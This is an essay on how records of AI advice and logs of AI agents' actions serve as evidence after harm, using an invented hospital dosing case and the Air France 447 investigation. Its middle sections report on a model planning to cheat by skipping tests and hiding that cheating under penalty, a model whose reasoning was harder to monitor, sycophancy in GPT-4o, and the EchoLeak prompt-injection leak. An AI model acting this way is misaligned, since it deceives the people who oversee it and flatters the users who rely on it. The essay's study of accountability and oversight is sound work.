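# Written records of AI advice as evidence after something goes wrong

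## An AI system that only writes, and the case for its record

A written record of AI advice consists of a person's stored prompt, the AI system's reply, the time and the model version. It becomes evidence when someone acts on the reply and harm follows. Other AI systems, which engineers call agents, issue commands directly to software or machines, and this leaves a different kind of record. People disagree about which type of system leaves investigators, safety engineers and courts in a better position after something goes wrong.

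In an invented case, a patient on a surgical ward is receiving a painkiller through an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a vein at a fixed rate. When the pain gets worse, a nurse types the patient's weight, kidney results and current infusion rate into an AI system and asks what to do. The system tells her to raise the rate to 4 millilitres an hour and gives two sentences of reasons. She reads them and sets the pump. By morning the patient's breathing has slowed dangerously. In a second version of the case, the only change is that the model sends the command to the pump itself, and the nurse learns of the new rate on her next round.

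A system that only writes leaves an *advice record*, the stored exchange just described, while one that sets the pump itself leaves an *action log*, the machine-made record of the commands it issued and their results. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that control robots and other physical equipment, suggests that people want such a log to show who requested the action, who executed it, what policy check applied and whether anyone overrode it.

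A *decision record* is a note of whether a person followed, altered or refused the advice, and why. Here only the nurse can write it, and the pump will run whether she does or not. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for the record of how an authority or a rule settled a doubtful claim. It also observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, and less often the step in between. The ward will probably still have the exchange and the pump's setting the next morning, but it may not have the nurse's reasoning.

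An agent can leave a lot of text too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes in an agent's activity log the prompts, any outside information the model received, its final outputs and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. But the record of a system that only writes stops at the nurse's screen, while an agent's record continues to the pump.

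People use these records for three purposes. *Attribution* is establishing how far the outcome was due to the AI's output, to a person or to something else, such as a mislabelled syringe. *Learning* is finding out what to change so that the harm does not recur. *Liability* is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, does not clearly separate the three when it describes audit trails, modelled on aircraft black boxes, that let independent analysts reconstruct events, identify causes and assign responsibility.

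The questions of what to fix, what caused the outcome and who is liable can have different answers. Suppose the dosing form expected the weight in kilograms without saying so, and the nurse typed pounds. The form should be fixed even if nobody can show that she relied on the model's reply. Attribution is harder, because it has to divide responsibility for the outcome between the form, the model and the nurse. Whatever the division, a court might make the hospital pay if the law holds employers answerable for their staff.

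### The argument in five premises

The case for text is that the writing system serves all three purposes better than the acting one. Spelled out, it needs five premises:

1. The text is everything the system contributes. The model touched nothing else on the ward.
2. Somebody keeps the exchange whole and unaltered.
3. A later reader can understand it.
4. That reader can tie it to what the person did.
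5. Those who need the record can obtain it and use it.

The case for the advice record requires only that it be more useful for attribution, learning and liability than the log the same system would have left if it had set the pump itself. A gap in the advice record doesn't weaken the case if the action log would have the same gap, but even a complete advice record doesn't support it if the action log would be just as complete.

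The purposes also depend on the premises to different degrees. A safety team that collects a thousand bad dosing replies can learn from them without knowing what each nurse did next, but attribution in a single case requires that knowledge. A patient's lawyer might have a legible exchange and still be unable to use it, because the vendor deleted the original or the court will not admit a copy.

### Where the parts come from

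No single work discussed here contains the whole argument, so this section assembles it from several. The oldest part comes from a debate about how to prevent harm rather than how to investigate it. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a non-profit that worked on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. He objected, among other things, that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to decide what to do with it.

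Karnofsky wrote the distinction between a tool and an agent as two short programs. Both first calculate which action would best serve some measure, given a fixed body of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while the agent executes the action. He thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in most or all modern software, and so could choose to run a system as a tool. The two versions of the ward differ in the same way, with a dose in place of the route. Karnofsky's account already contains, in substance, the premise that the text is everything the system contributes. It also contains part of the premise that a reader can understand the text, since he expected a very capable AI in tool mode to allow "transparent views" into its reasoning and predictions, with no reason to fear deliberate deception.

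His argument concerns safety, however, and a feature that makes tools attractive for safety also makes them harder to use as evidence. The user of a map can print the route, email it to a friend or ignore it. That freedom keeps the person in charge, but it also lets them follow, alter or drop the advice without leaving a trace.

The institute's side replied within months that showing somebody a plan is much harder to specify than the phrase suggests. A chess program can tell a player to move a pawn, but the full explanation is a search tree of billions of positions. Any explanation short enough to read is a selection from that tree, and a program that selects explanations for their effect on the reader can steer the reader. The institute's side also pointed out that most software acts without first offering a suggestion, as when cars apply stability control or trading programs place orders,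 because human advice is often too slow or too expensive to be worth having. If that is right, many of the systems whose failures people will most want to investigate were never candidates for a text-only design.

As in the chess example, two sentences of reasons under a recommendation may be readable and yet not describe how the model arrived at 4 millilitres. Ezell and colleagues note the same limit for chains of thought, which are useful to an investigator but not always faithful to the reasoning behind the output. This limit seems to weaken the premise about understanding more for repairing the model than for judging the nurse. A reader deciding whether she acted reasonably needs to understand what was on her screen, but an engineer repairing the model needs to know why it was there, and the exchange may not contain that.

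A second body of writing, on traceability, is explicitly concerned with evidence. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of policy recommendations, called for infrastructure to support audits and, where a criminal investigation requires it, forensic analysis. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) required more broadly that people be able to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose. Cobbe, Lee and Singh, in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), proposed "reviewability", which means keeping technical and organisational records so that others can assess both individual decisions and the process around them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) described traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced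 a system's behaviour at a given time.

All of this supports keeping good records, but little of it favours text over action. Kroll's requirement even poses a problem for the case for text, because the exchange on the ward doesn't include how the developer trained the model or why the hospital chose to use it for dosing. An action log wouldn't include that either, so the requirement favours neither record, and neither is enough by itself.

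Research on agents supports the comparison better, though somewhat indirectly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that agents carry out extended chains of actions that "may be difficult to reconstruct after the fact". In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The log includes both steps but omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, a retry with different wording, and a person's approval of the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the rule throughout or tried to get round it. A system that answers one question with one reply has no such chain of actions to reconstruct.

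The premise that a reader can tie the text to what the person did has the least support. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, quotes one participant who called the lack of traceability a "significant issue" at his organisation, where users copied AI-generated content into their work without a record of where it came from. One interview shows that this happens, but not how often. A decision record would connect the text to the action, but only if someone writes it before the outcome is known. Brandes observes that if it is written afterwards, readers cannot distinguish an accurate account from an excuse made up to fit the outcome. A nurse who explains at the inquiry why she trusted the reply may be telling the truth and still be unable to prove it. Writing the record promptly does not guarantee honesty either. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi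 and colleagues in which some respondents described coworkers who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

### Two rival views

One rival view holds that action logs are better evidence than advice records because no unrecorded human step intervenes. If the AI system set the pump, the log can include both the command and the pump's response, with their times. If the nurse set it, the pump's memory might show 5 millilitres where the reply recommended 4. She may have misread the figure, judged the patient's pain for herself, or taken a colleague's word, but the advice record would not show any of this. How far her choice breaks the link between the reply and the harm is a separate question of causation.

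Nian and colleagues come nearest to this position, though they don't compare actions with advice. They hold that no agent system can be accountable unless its actions leave enough trustworthy evidence to reconstruct them, check them against policy and trace who was responsible. They also report that a layer that checked each action before it ran, and wrote a record that would reveal tampering, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a negligible delay for an infusion pump.

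Of the existing approaches that the same paper surveys, only two provided any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. The paper also distinguishes between the actions a log covers and the actions an investigator can recover from it. For example, a log may note that an agent queried a database but omit both the query and the answer. The equivalent on the ward would be an entry recording that the rate had changed without giving the rate. So the view that action logs are better applies to logs that engineers could build but many agents do not have.

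A cautious hospital would probably restore the human step by having the nurse confirm the command before the pump carried it out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) works through a constructed case of this sort, in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log holds a confirmation under a user's account, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching one. If the server's log is complete, the auditors can find that the email broke the firm's policy. They cannot establish what the user understood or intended, even with every record. One click on "confirm" may reveal less about the nurse's judgement than her reading a reply and keying in a number.

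The other rival view is that the channel matters less than who writes the records, who holds them and who may examine them. Zhao's group built their method around who writes each record. Signatures can show that nobody altered the entries in a log, but only a second record, from a writer the agent does not control, can reveal an event the log left out. In their example of an email that complied, the finding rests on three records with separate writers: the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway that delivered the message. Brandes reaches a compatible result for decision records, which can be false and still pass every mechanical check.

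Ezell and colleagues point out that when only the developer holds incident data, outsiders cannot analyse it or hold the developer to account, and developers have poor incentives to share what they find. Their example is EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories described what happened but left out the information needed to pinpoint how and why the system followed the instructions.

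On the ward, the pump logs the dose whether a nurse enters it on the AI's advice or an AI agent sets it directly, and neither the nurse nor the AI vendor writes that log. In both cases, an investigator who can demand the pump's data and the vendor's files is well placed, while one who must rely on the vendor's goodwill is not. Defenders of text-only systems reply that advice must leave the developer's hands to work, because the nurse has to read it, whereas an agent can act while its prompts and chain of thought stay on the developer's servers. The hospital can therefore hold a copy of the advice that the vendor does not control, if someone there has arranged to keep one.

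## What each kind of record contains and how long it is kept

A hospital's own copy of the advice may still omit what an inquiry most needs. The two sample records below use invented values for the ward example, and "no entry" marks what each one lacks. The first is the advice record from the version in which the nurse asks a question and then sets the pump herself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and account | 02:10, the night nurse's login |
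| Model version | 3.2 |
| Prompt | Weight 61 kg, kidney results, infusion running at 2.0 ml/h, pain worse; asks what to do |
| Reply | Raise the rate to 4.0 ml/h, with two sentences of reasons |
| What the nurse read | No entry |
| What she believed | No entry |
| What she did | No entry |

The second is the action log from the version in which the model sets the pump.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
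| Time and account | 02:10 to 03:00, the agent's own account |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Input | 02:10, pump rate of 2.0 ml/h; weight and kidney results from the chart |
| Command | 02:11, set the rate to 4.0 ml/h |
| Result | 02:11, pump accepts the command; 03:00, pump reports 4.0 ml/h |
| A person's reason for the change | No entry |
| Drug that reached the patient, and its effect | No entry, unless sensors feed the log |

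Software could record that the reply stayed open on the nurse's screen for forty seconds, but not whether she read past the first line or believed the figure came from the hospital's own protocol. The rate she entered will be in the pump's memory, a separate file that someone has to find and match to the exchange by its time.

The action log contains no human reason for the dose because nobody judged it at 02:11. An engineer had earlier fixed the range of rates the agent could set, and a manager had allowed it to run at night, but the log doesn't include those decisions. "Accepts" in the result field means only that the pump stored a setting. A kinked line or a syringe of the wrong strength could leave the same entries, and only a flow sensor or a breathing monitor connected to the log would show the difference.

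*RAI Black Box*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes a fuller record. It calls for continuously recording sensor data, the system's internal status and decisions, the behaviour of both system and operator, and the effects, all with time and location. On the ward, this would add the nurse's keystrokes and the patient's breathing, but still not the nurse's reasons. CSIRO leaves designers to decide what to record and where to store it, and warns that such a recorder may collect sensitive data.

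### What an investigator needs beyond the exchange

What a record should contain depends on what could have gone wrong. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three kinds. *System factors* are present before anyone uses the system, such as flawed training data or a fault in the scaffolding (the code that assembles a model's inputs and passes its outputs to other software). *Contextual factors* arise in a particular use, such as a vague request or a web page with false content. *Cognitive errors* are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term does not imply that the model has a humanlike mind.

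They then match each item of information to the causes it helps identify. The table below condenses their scheme and applies it to the ward in the last column.

| Information | Causes it helps to identify | In the nurse's copy of the exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Contextual | Yes |
| Outside information given to the model | Contextual | Only if she pasted it in or the reply quotes it |
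| System prompt | System | No |
| Scaffolding logs | System | No |
| Chain of thought | All three | Usually not in full |
| Replies and actions | All three | The reply, yes |
| Times and identifiers | All three | In part |
| System documentation and change logs | System | No |
| Exact version, settings and access to the model | All three, mainly by reconstructing the incident | The version at most |
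| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual | No |

The nurse's copy contains the least information about system factors, and an action log alone would contain no more. Tool information differs more between the two versions of the ward. When the model controls the pump, the pump is one of its tools, and Ezell and colleagues would have the developer retain the pump's state before, during and after the command, along with any errors. A system that only writes has no pump to document, but it may still use tools to search the web or the hospital's guidelines, and a search that returned an outdated guideline could explain the whole error.

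Ezell's group proposes that incident reports include, by default, only redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. Developers and deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) would keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component and give them to investigators on request. This would protect patients' data, but anyone who isn't an investigator would see roughly what the nurse can see.

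### Inputs that the chat window does not show

A saved conversation seldom includes everything the system was given, even where it includes the full output. A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that the developer adds to every conversation in its own interface. In May 2025, as Ezell and colleagues recount, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, and it began to bring up an alleged genocide of white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A user who saved one of those conversations had a record of the strange reply but not of the instruction behind it.

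Stored memory is harder to spot because it differs from one account to the next. OpenAI says that even ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history, can draw on existing memories, custom instructions and plugins if the user leaves personalisation on. Suppose the nurse's account held a note from an earlier chat that the ward uses half-strength syringes, and the model doubled the rate to compensate, but the pharmacy had gone back to full strength in the spring. Both specimen records would omit the note, so the reply would look like an arithmetic error even though the model had calculated correctly from outdated information.

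Memory also qualifies the claim that a writing system contributes only its reply, because a conversation may leave a note that shapes later ones. The note may do no harm until somebody asks a different question weeks later, when the cause of the problem is an earlier conversation that nobody thought to save.

A product's name also does not identify which version of the model answered. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI found the cause hard to identify, but suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. If a record says only "GPT-4o", a reader cannot tell whether the reply came before or after the update. The reader would need both the date of the reply and the change log.

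To run the model again on the same input, an investigator needs the model itself and two settings. *Temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the *seed* is the number that starts the random process. An agent also has a system prompt, a version and often a memory, so an action log can have the same gaps.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

The model generated the two sentences under the nurse's recommendation as output, just as it generated the number 4.0. They may mention the patient's weight and kidneys but omit the note about syringes. Engineers therefore read the chain of thought, which can reveal much more. During one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, Baker and colleagues (2025) could see in the chain of thought that the model planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code.

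But training can change what a model writes in its chain of thought. Baker and colleagues also found that penalising a model for reasoning about such cheating can lead it to keep cheating while hiding the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite both results, and base their caution about chains of thought on earlier work by Turpin and colleagues (2023). A plan to cheat in the chain of thought is therefore a strong lead for an investigator, but the absence of one does not show that the model did not cheat.

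The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. The results suggest that a more capable model's reasoning text may be a less complete record of what drove it, but they don't show that Astra's everyday explanations are false.

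Some outside experts worry more about where Astra's design could lead than about Astra itself. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work before it produces any words. Fortune (2026) reported experts' fears that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

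The same doubt applies on the ward, both to the reasons the nurse read and to an agent's stated plan for its command to the pump.

### Screenshots, provider logs and hash chains

A screenshot is quick to make and shows what the person saw, including any warning beside the reply. It can also outlast the original, since OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a ChatGPT conversation once the user deletes it. But a screenshot omits all hidden inputs, and someone can change the text in the browser before taking it or edit the image afterwards.

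The provider's log may hold the exact input, the model version and the time on the provider's own clock. It shows what the server sent, which is usually what the screen displayed, though an app can cut off a long reply or fail to load part of it. The log and a screenshot work best together. Ezell and colleagues note that a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include the conversation's identifier, which lets the company find the matching log. If a nurse saved that identifier with her screenshot, an inquiry could check the screenshot against the log.

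The provider's copy also has a weakness, because the provider may be a party to the dispute and can edit its own files. Engineers can make later changes detectable with a *hash chain*. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in the chain each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry and the fingerprint before it. The following toy version uses sums a reader can check by hand. It adds the time, written as a number, to ten times the rate and seven times the previous fingerprint, then keeps the last three digits of the total.

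| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10, pump at 2.0 ml/h | 210 + 20 | 230 |
| 02:11, agent sets 4.0 ml/h | 211 + 40 + 7 × 230 = 1861 | 861 |
| 03:00, pump at 4.0 ml/h | 300 + 40 + 7 × 861 = 6367 | 367 |

Suppose someone later changes the second entry to 3.0 ml/h. Its fingerprint should now be 851, which does not match the stored 861. If the forger replaces that too, the third entry's fingerprint should be 297 instead of 367. The forger can make the chain consistent again by recalculating every fingerprint to the end of the log, but a copy of the original last fingerprint held by someone else would reveal the change. If the hospital received 367 from the vendor at 03:00, a log that ends in 297 differs from the one that existed at that time.

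The toy rule is far too easy to cheat, because changing the second entry to 02:21 and 3.0 ml/h leaves its fingerprint at 861. Real hash functions produce fingerprints so long and so sensitive to every character that nobody has a practical way to forge a matching entry. A chain works as well for prompts and replies as for pump commands. Like the signatures on a log, it cannot reveal an event that the first writer left out.

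### How long providers keep the text

A record also has to exist when somebody asks for it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out the periods for consumer accounts, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* does the same for business customers. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers its chat product. Many hospitals would use neither company's chat product directly but an app that sends prompts through an *API*, the channel by which one company's software calls another's, and OpenAI describes its periods for that in its developer documentation. The main terms, as of October 2026, are these:

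| Service | Usual period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days on company systems | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Zero-retention agreements; longer for flagged content |
| OpenAI, saved ChatGPT chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days on company systems | Workspace rules; security needs |
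| OpenAI, temporary ChatGPT chats | Up to 30 days | Saving the chat makes it a regular one |
| OpenAI, API monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Zero-retention agreements; longer to prevent harm |

Legal obligations, including a court's order to preserve data, override these periods. The 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues gave for Anthropic in 2025 still applies to its API, but not to saved chats, which can last for years if nobody deletes them. The main risk to the record is therefore that the user deletes it. The nurse can delete the conversation the next morning, even just to tidy up, and a month later the provider may have no copy.

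API logs are deleted automatically by default. If the patient's family complains in the sixth week, the vendor's default log is already gone, and the inquiry depends on what the hospital or the maker of the app saved. Business customers can export records before they are deleted, but they have to arrange it. OpenAI keeps the logs on its compliance platform for 30 days and advises customers who want them longer to download them continuously. Anthropic's five-year training copies won't help the family much, because the company removes the details that would connect a conversation to a person.

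Records of an AI's actions can also be kept longer than records of its advice, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the case for text. When software makes a plain chat request to OpenAI's API, the company generally keeps only the monitoring log. For its agents interface, OpenAI also keeps the data the agent needs for its task until the customer deletes it, and a zero-retention agreement does not cover that interface. However, an agent's records are more scattered. Data that a model sends to an outside service through OpenAI's Responses interface falls under that service's own rules, and the temporary workspace where the model runs code is deleted when it expires.

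Under a *zero-retention* agreement, the provider does not keep prompts and replies after processing them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, since any stored copy can leak. But it makes any later inquiry harder, because the customer's file is the only record and investigators cannot check it against a copy the customer does not control.

The two companies have recently changed their retention rules in different directions. Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even from customers with zero-retention arrangements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It argues that some misuse is visible only across many requests, as when an attacker submits hundreds of variations of one prompt. Its employees cannot read the stored text by default, and each time an approved reviewer reads it, the access is recorded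 in a log that the reviewer cannot alter.

OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that it would look for the same patterns without keeping readable text itself. Automated systems examine related interactions on storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's storage under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive the type and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share the text behind it. The first policy leaves a second copy outside the hospital's control for a month, whereas OpenAI's gives the hospital the evidence and the choice of whether anyone sees it. Both companies designed these arrangements to detect misuse, so a nurse's ordinary question about a painkiller probably wouldn't trigger an alert under either.

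### Logging duties in the European Union

European law will require longer retention for some systems. The AI Act's strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include systems for uses listed in the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and systems that are part of certain regulated products. *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

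*Article 19 Automatically generated logs* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its name, to keep those logs for at least six months when they are under its control, unless other law, in particular on data protection, sets a different period. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for deployers. For the ward, these duties could apply to the maker of the dosing system and the hospital. Six months would be long enough for the family that complains in week six, but not for one that first consults a lawyer a year later.

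None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the three logging articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

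A dosing assistant sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. The amendments also let the European Commission relax the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 for some products where sector law already gives equal or better protection, and the Commission has until August 2027 to specify which. A general chatbot that the nurse opens on her own initiative might not count as high-risk, in which case the six-month minimum would not apply.

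Where the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU AI Act applies, the log must include events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after its sale and supervising its operation. A maker could reasonably conclude that this includes the full prompt and reply, but the article does not list them. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must cover the period of each use, the database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result, but not why they accepted the match. No equivalent rule requires a log to name, for example, the nurse who checked a dose.

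## What flight recorders teach about recording advice

Aviation regulators have required detailed records for decades, and proposals for AI logs often use the aircraft black box as a model. An airliner normally carries two recorders. The *flight data recorder* stores measurements such as speed, altitude and engine power, and the movements of the pilots' controls. The *cockpit voice recorder* stores cockpit sound, including part of the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and any alarms.

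On the ward, the pump's memory records some of what a flight data recorder would, but nothing there resembles a cockpit voice recorder. A voice recorder can capture someone's reason for an action as they take it, if they say it aloud. Pilots often do, because they work in pairs and airlines train them to announce what they change, whereas a nurse alone at a screen has nobody to tell.

However, neither recorder was originally meant to hold advice from a machine, and many systems in a modern cockpit give it. After one accident, investigators had an almost complete record of the pilot's actions but only a partial record of the instructions he had received from his instruments.

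### The crossbars of Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 2:10 the next morning, over the Atlantic, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. With the captain on his rest break, the copilot in the right seat took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aeroplane climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the crew never identified the stall. The aeroplane hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

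The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation authority, the BEA, closely examines the *flight director*. This computer works out how the pilot should pitch and roll to reach a target, such as a set altitude, and shows this as two green crossbars in the middle of each pilot's main display. To follow the advice, the pilot steers until the aeroplane's symbol sits on the bars. The flight director moves nothing itself, so it resembles an AI system that only writes.

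The data recorder held around 1,300 parameters, including whether the crossbars were showing but not their position. The investigators therefore knew that the pilots had received orders, but not what the orders were. A similar log on the ward would record that the nurse received a reply at 02:10 but omit the 4.0.

Investigators had to do some interpreting even with the entries for "showing" and "not showing". The entries changed almost simultaneously on the two sides, so the investigators could rule out that the pilots had switched the flight directors off by hand. But at 2:10:05 the recorder registered the loss of the right-hand flight director while the right-hand display still showed bars, because that display had switched to the orders from the other computer.

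The investigators recalculated the missing orders. For this they needed the airspeed measured on the right-hand side, which the recorder had not stored. They estimated it from the rest of the recorded data, fault messages in the flight computers' memories, and maintenance messages that the aeroplane had transmitted automatically before the crash. From these sources they could tell when the right-hand probe began to ice up, to within about a second and a half, and that it had cleared for good by 2:10:46, but not how long it had been blocked in between.

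The team therefore worked through two cases, one with the longest possible blockage and one with the shortest, and had no grounds for preferring either. This gave them a highest and a lowest possible position for the pitch bar, which were sometimes close together. For two periods totalling 14 seconds, they could establish only the highest position. The table gives the reconstructed sequence for the first minute and a half.

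| Time | Crossbars | What the pitch bar was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2:10:08 | Showing | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:08 to 2:10:17 | Absent | |
| 2:10:17 to 2:10:21 | Showing | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:21 to 2:10:26 | Absent | |
| 2:10:26 to 2:10:36 | Showing | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 2:10:36 to 2:10:42 | Absent | |
| 2:10:42 to 2:10:43 | Showing | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
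| 2:10:43 to 2:10:47 | Absent | |
| 2:10:47 to 2:11:40 | Showing | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

The flight director's bars came back twice more before the end, for about six seconds and then for one. The target of 6,000 feet a minute was roughly the rate at which the aeroplane was already climbing, so the flight director's advice had changed from holding altitude to continuing the mistaken climb. Small text on the display gave the new target, but neither pilot read it out.

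At about this point the pilot was getting conflicting advice. The copilot in the left seat noticed the climb and told him to go back down. The pitch bar at first also indicated nose down, and the pilot's inputs matched it. Then it indicated nose up, and he did not lower the nose enough to do what his colleague had asked. The investigators had the colleague's words from the voice recorder and the pilot's response from the recorded position of his control stick, but they had to compute what the pitch bar had indicated.

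### Whether the pilot followed the bars

The stall warning began at 2:10:51, four seconds after the bars reappeared for their longest period on the display. They indicated that the nose should be slightly raised, but recovering from a stall requires lowering it. In the following seconds, the aeroplane's symbol stayed close to the pitch bar and on average a little above it.

The BEA thought it likely that the pilot had tried to follow the flight director bar, perhaps believing it would keep him at his cruising altitude. It was more cautious in its recommendations, where it said the crew may not have followed the flight director, or even noticed the bars appearing and disappearing. Another possible source of the pilot's inputs was the take-off stall procedure, which he had learned by heart. That procedure gives a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, and the bars may have led him towards the same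 angle.

An action that matches the advice is therefore weaker evidence of reliance than it looks. If the hospital's printed protocol also gave 4.0 ml/h, the nurse could have set that rate without being influenced by the AI system. Even complete copies of the reply and the pump's memory would not show whether the nurse followed the AI system or the protocol.

The investigators also suspected the flight director because of its design. When the speed readings failed, the autopilot and the automatic throttle disconnected, and the crew would have had to press a button to re-engage either one. The flight directors stayed engaged throughout. Their bars disappeared when the computers rejected the speed data and reappeared automatically when the data looked consistent again. The BEA argued that this made the bars more credible, since a pilot who had seen them disappear when they were unreliable could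 take their return as a sign that they were reliable again. The bars were also bright and central, while the pilot could learn of their new target only by reading small text during the busiest minute of the flight. The procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch the flight directors off, but this crew never called for that procedure.

This argument is about how much weight a pilot would probably give the bars, and it does not prove what this pilot did. The final report accordingly lists the bars as one of several factors that could explain why the crew disregarded the stall warning, alongside limited stall training, earlier brief warnings that could have seemed false, and possible confusion between a stall and flying too fast. If the recorder had stored the bars' position, the investigators would not have had to recalculate it and accept margins of error, but they would still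 have had to infer whether the pilot was following the bars.

The way the bars appeared and disappeared also bears on what an advice record should contain. Suppose the nurse asks for a second answer and it replaces the first on her screen. A record that keeps only the second answer, or keeps both without the times each was visible, has the same defect as a data recorder that stores the fact that there was an order but not what it was.

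### The alarm that nobody mentioned

The stall warning is a useful comparison because its record was almost complete. The voice recorder picked up the warning, a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall", and the flight data let investigators check that it had sounded when it should. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it, nor did the captain after he returned to the cockpit.

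The investigators knew the advice, its timing and the pilots' actions, but they still could not say why the pilots did not respond. The BEA offered several explanations. The pilots may not have registered the warning, because another alarm had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. Or they may have heard it and thought it was false. The pilot flying applied full power, which would be consistent with having recognised a stall, but he had reduced power shortly before and may have thought that this had triggered the warning.

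Air France's procedures should have filled part of this gap. Its manual required each pilot to call out any action that affected the flight path or the state of a system, so that the other could check it. In ordinary flying, these callouts also leave a spoken record of the pilots' decisions. Under severe stress, the two men largely stopped announcing their intentions, so investigators lost evidence and each pilot lost the other's help. A hospital that relies on staff to explain their use of AI advice should expect the explanations to be least detailed in emergencies, when investigators are most likely to need them.

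The aeroplane also gave advice in text. A central screen lists faults and the actions to take, seven lines at a time in order of priority, and a pilot can clear a message after dealing with it to reveal the next. The recorders did not show whether anybody had cleared one. Although on-screen text is easy to store, the investigators had to reconstruct what the screen would have displayed. They assumed that nobody had cleared a message, because no one on the voice recording spoke of doing so.

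Before the search teams found the recorders, the investigators had little to work with except the maintenance messages. One message, about a missing flight-path symbol, seemed to imply that the crew had selected a particular display mode, and the investigators accepted this in their interim analysis. The data recorder later showed that the crew had never selected that mode, and the investigators discovered that the aeroplane could send the message whichever mode was in use. A genuine machine-made log can still lead readers to a false conclusion about what a person did if they misunderstand what triggers an entry.

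### What the investigators wanted recorded

At the time, the rules required recorders to store the flight parameters displayed on the left-hand side of the cockpit, but the pilot flying was on the right. The recorder stored the left-hand airspeed, but if that became invalid, it switched to the right-hand one without explicitly recording the change. The investigators also could not tell whether anyone had tried to re-engage the autopilot, because a failed attempt left no entry.

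The BEA asked the European and American regulators to require flight recorders to capture the crossbars' position and the flight parameters shown on the right-hand display. It also asked them to consider requiring the same for speed and motion data from every source the aircraft's systems use, including sources not on display. An AI system that gives its advice in text would easily meet the first request, as long as somebody keeps the text. The second would be harder to meet, because it would mean also keeping the system prompt, stored memories and search results that went into the reply.

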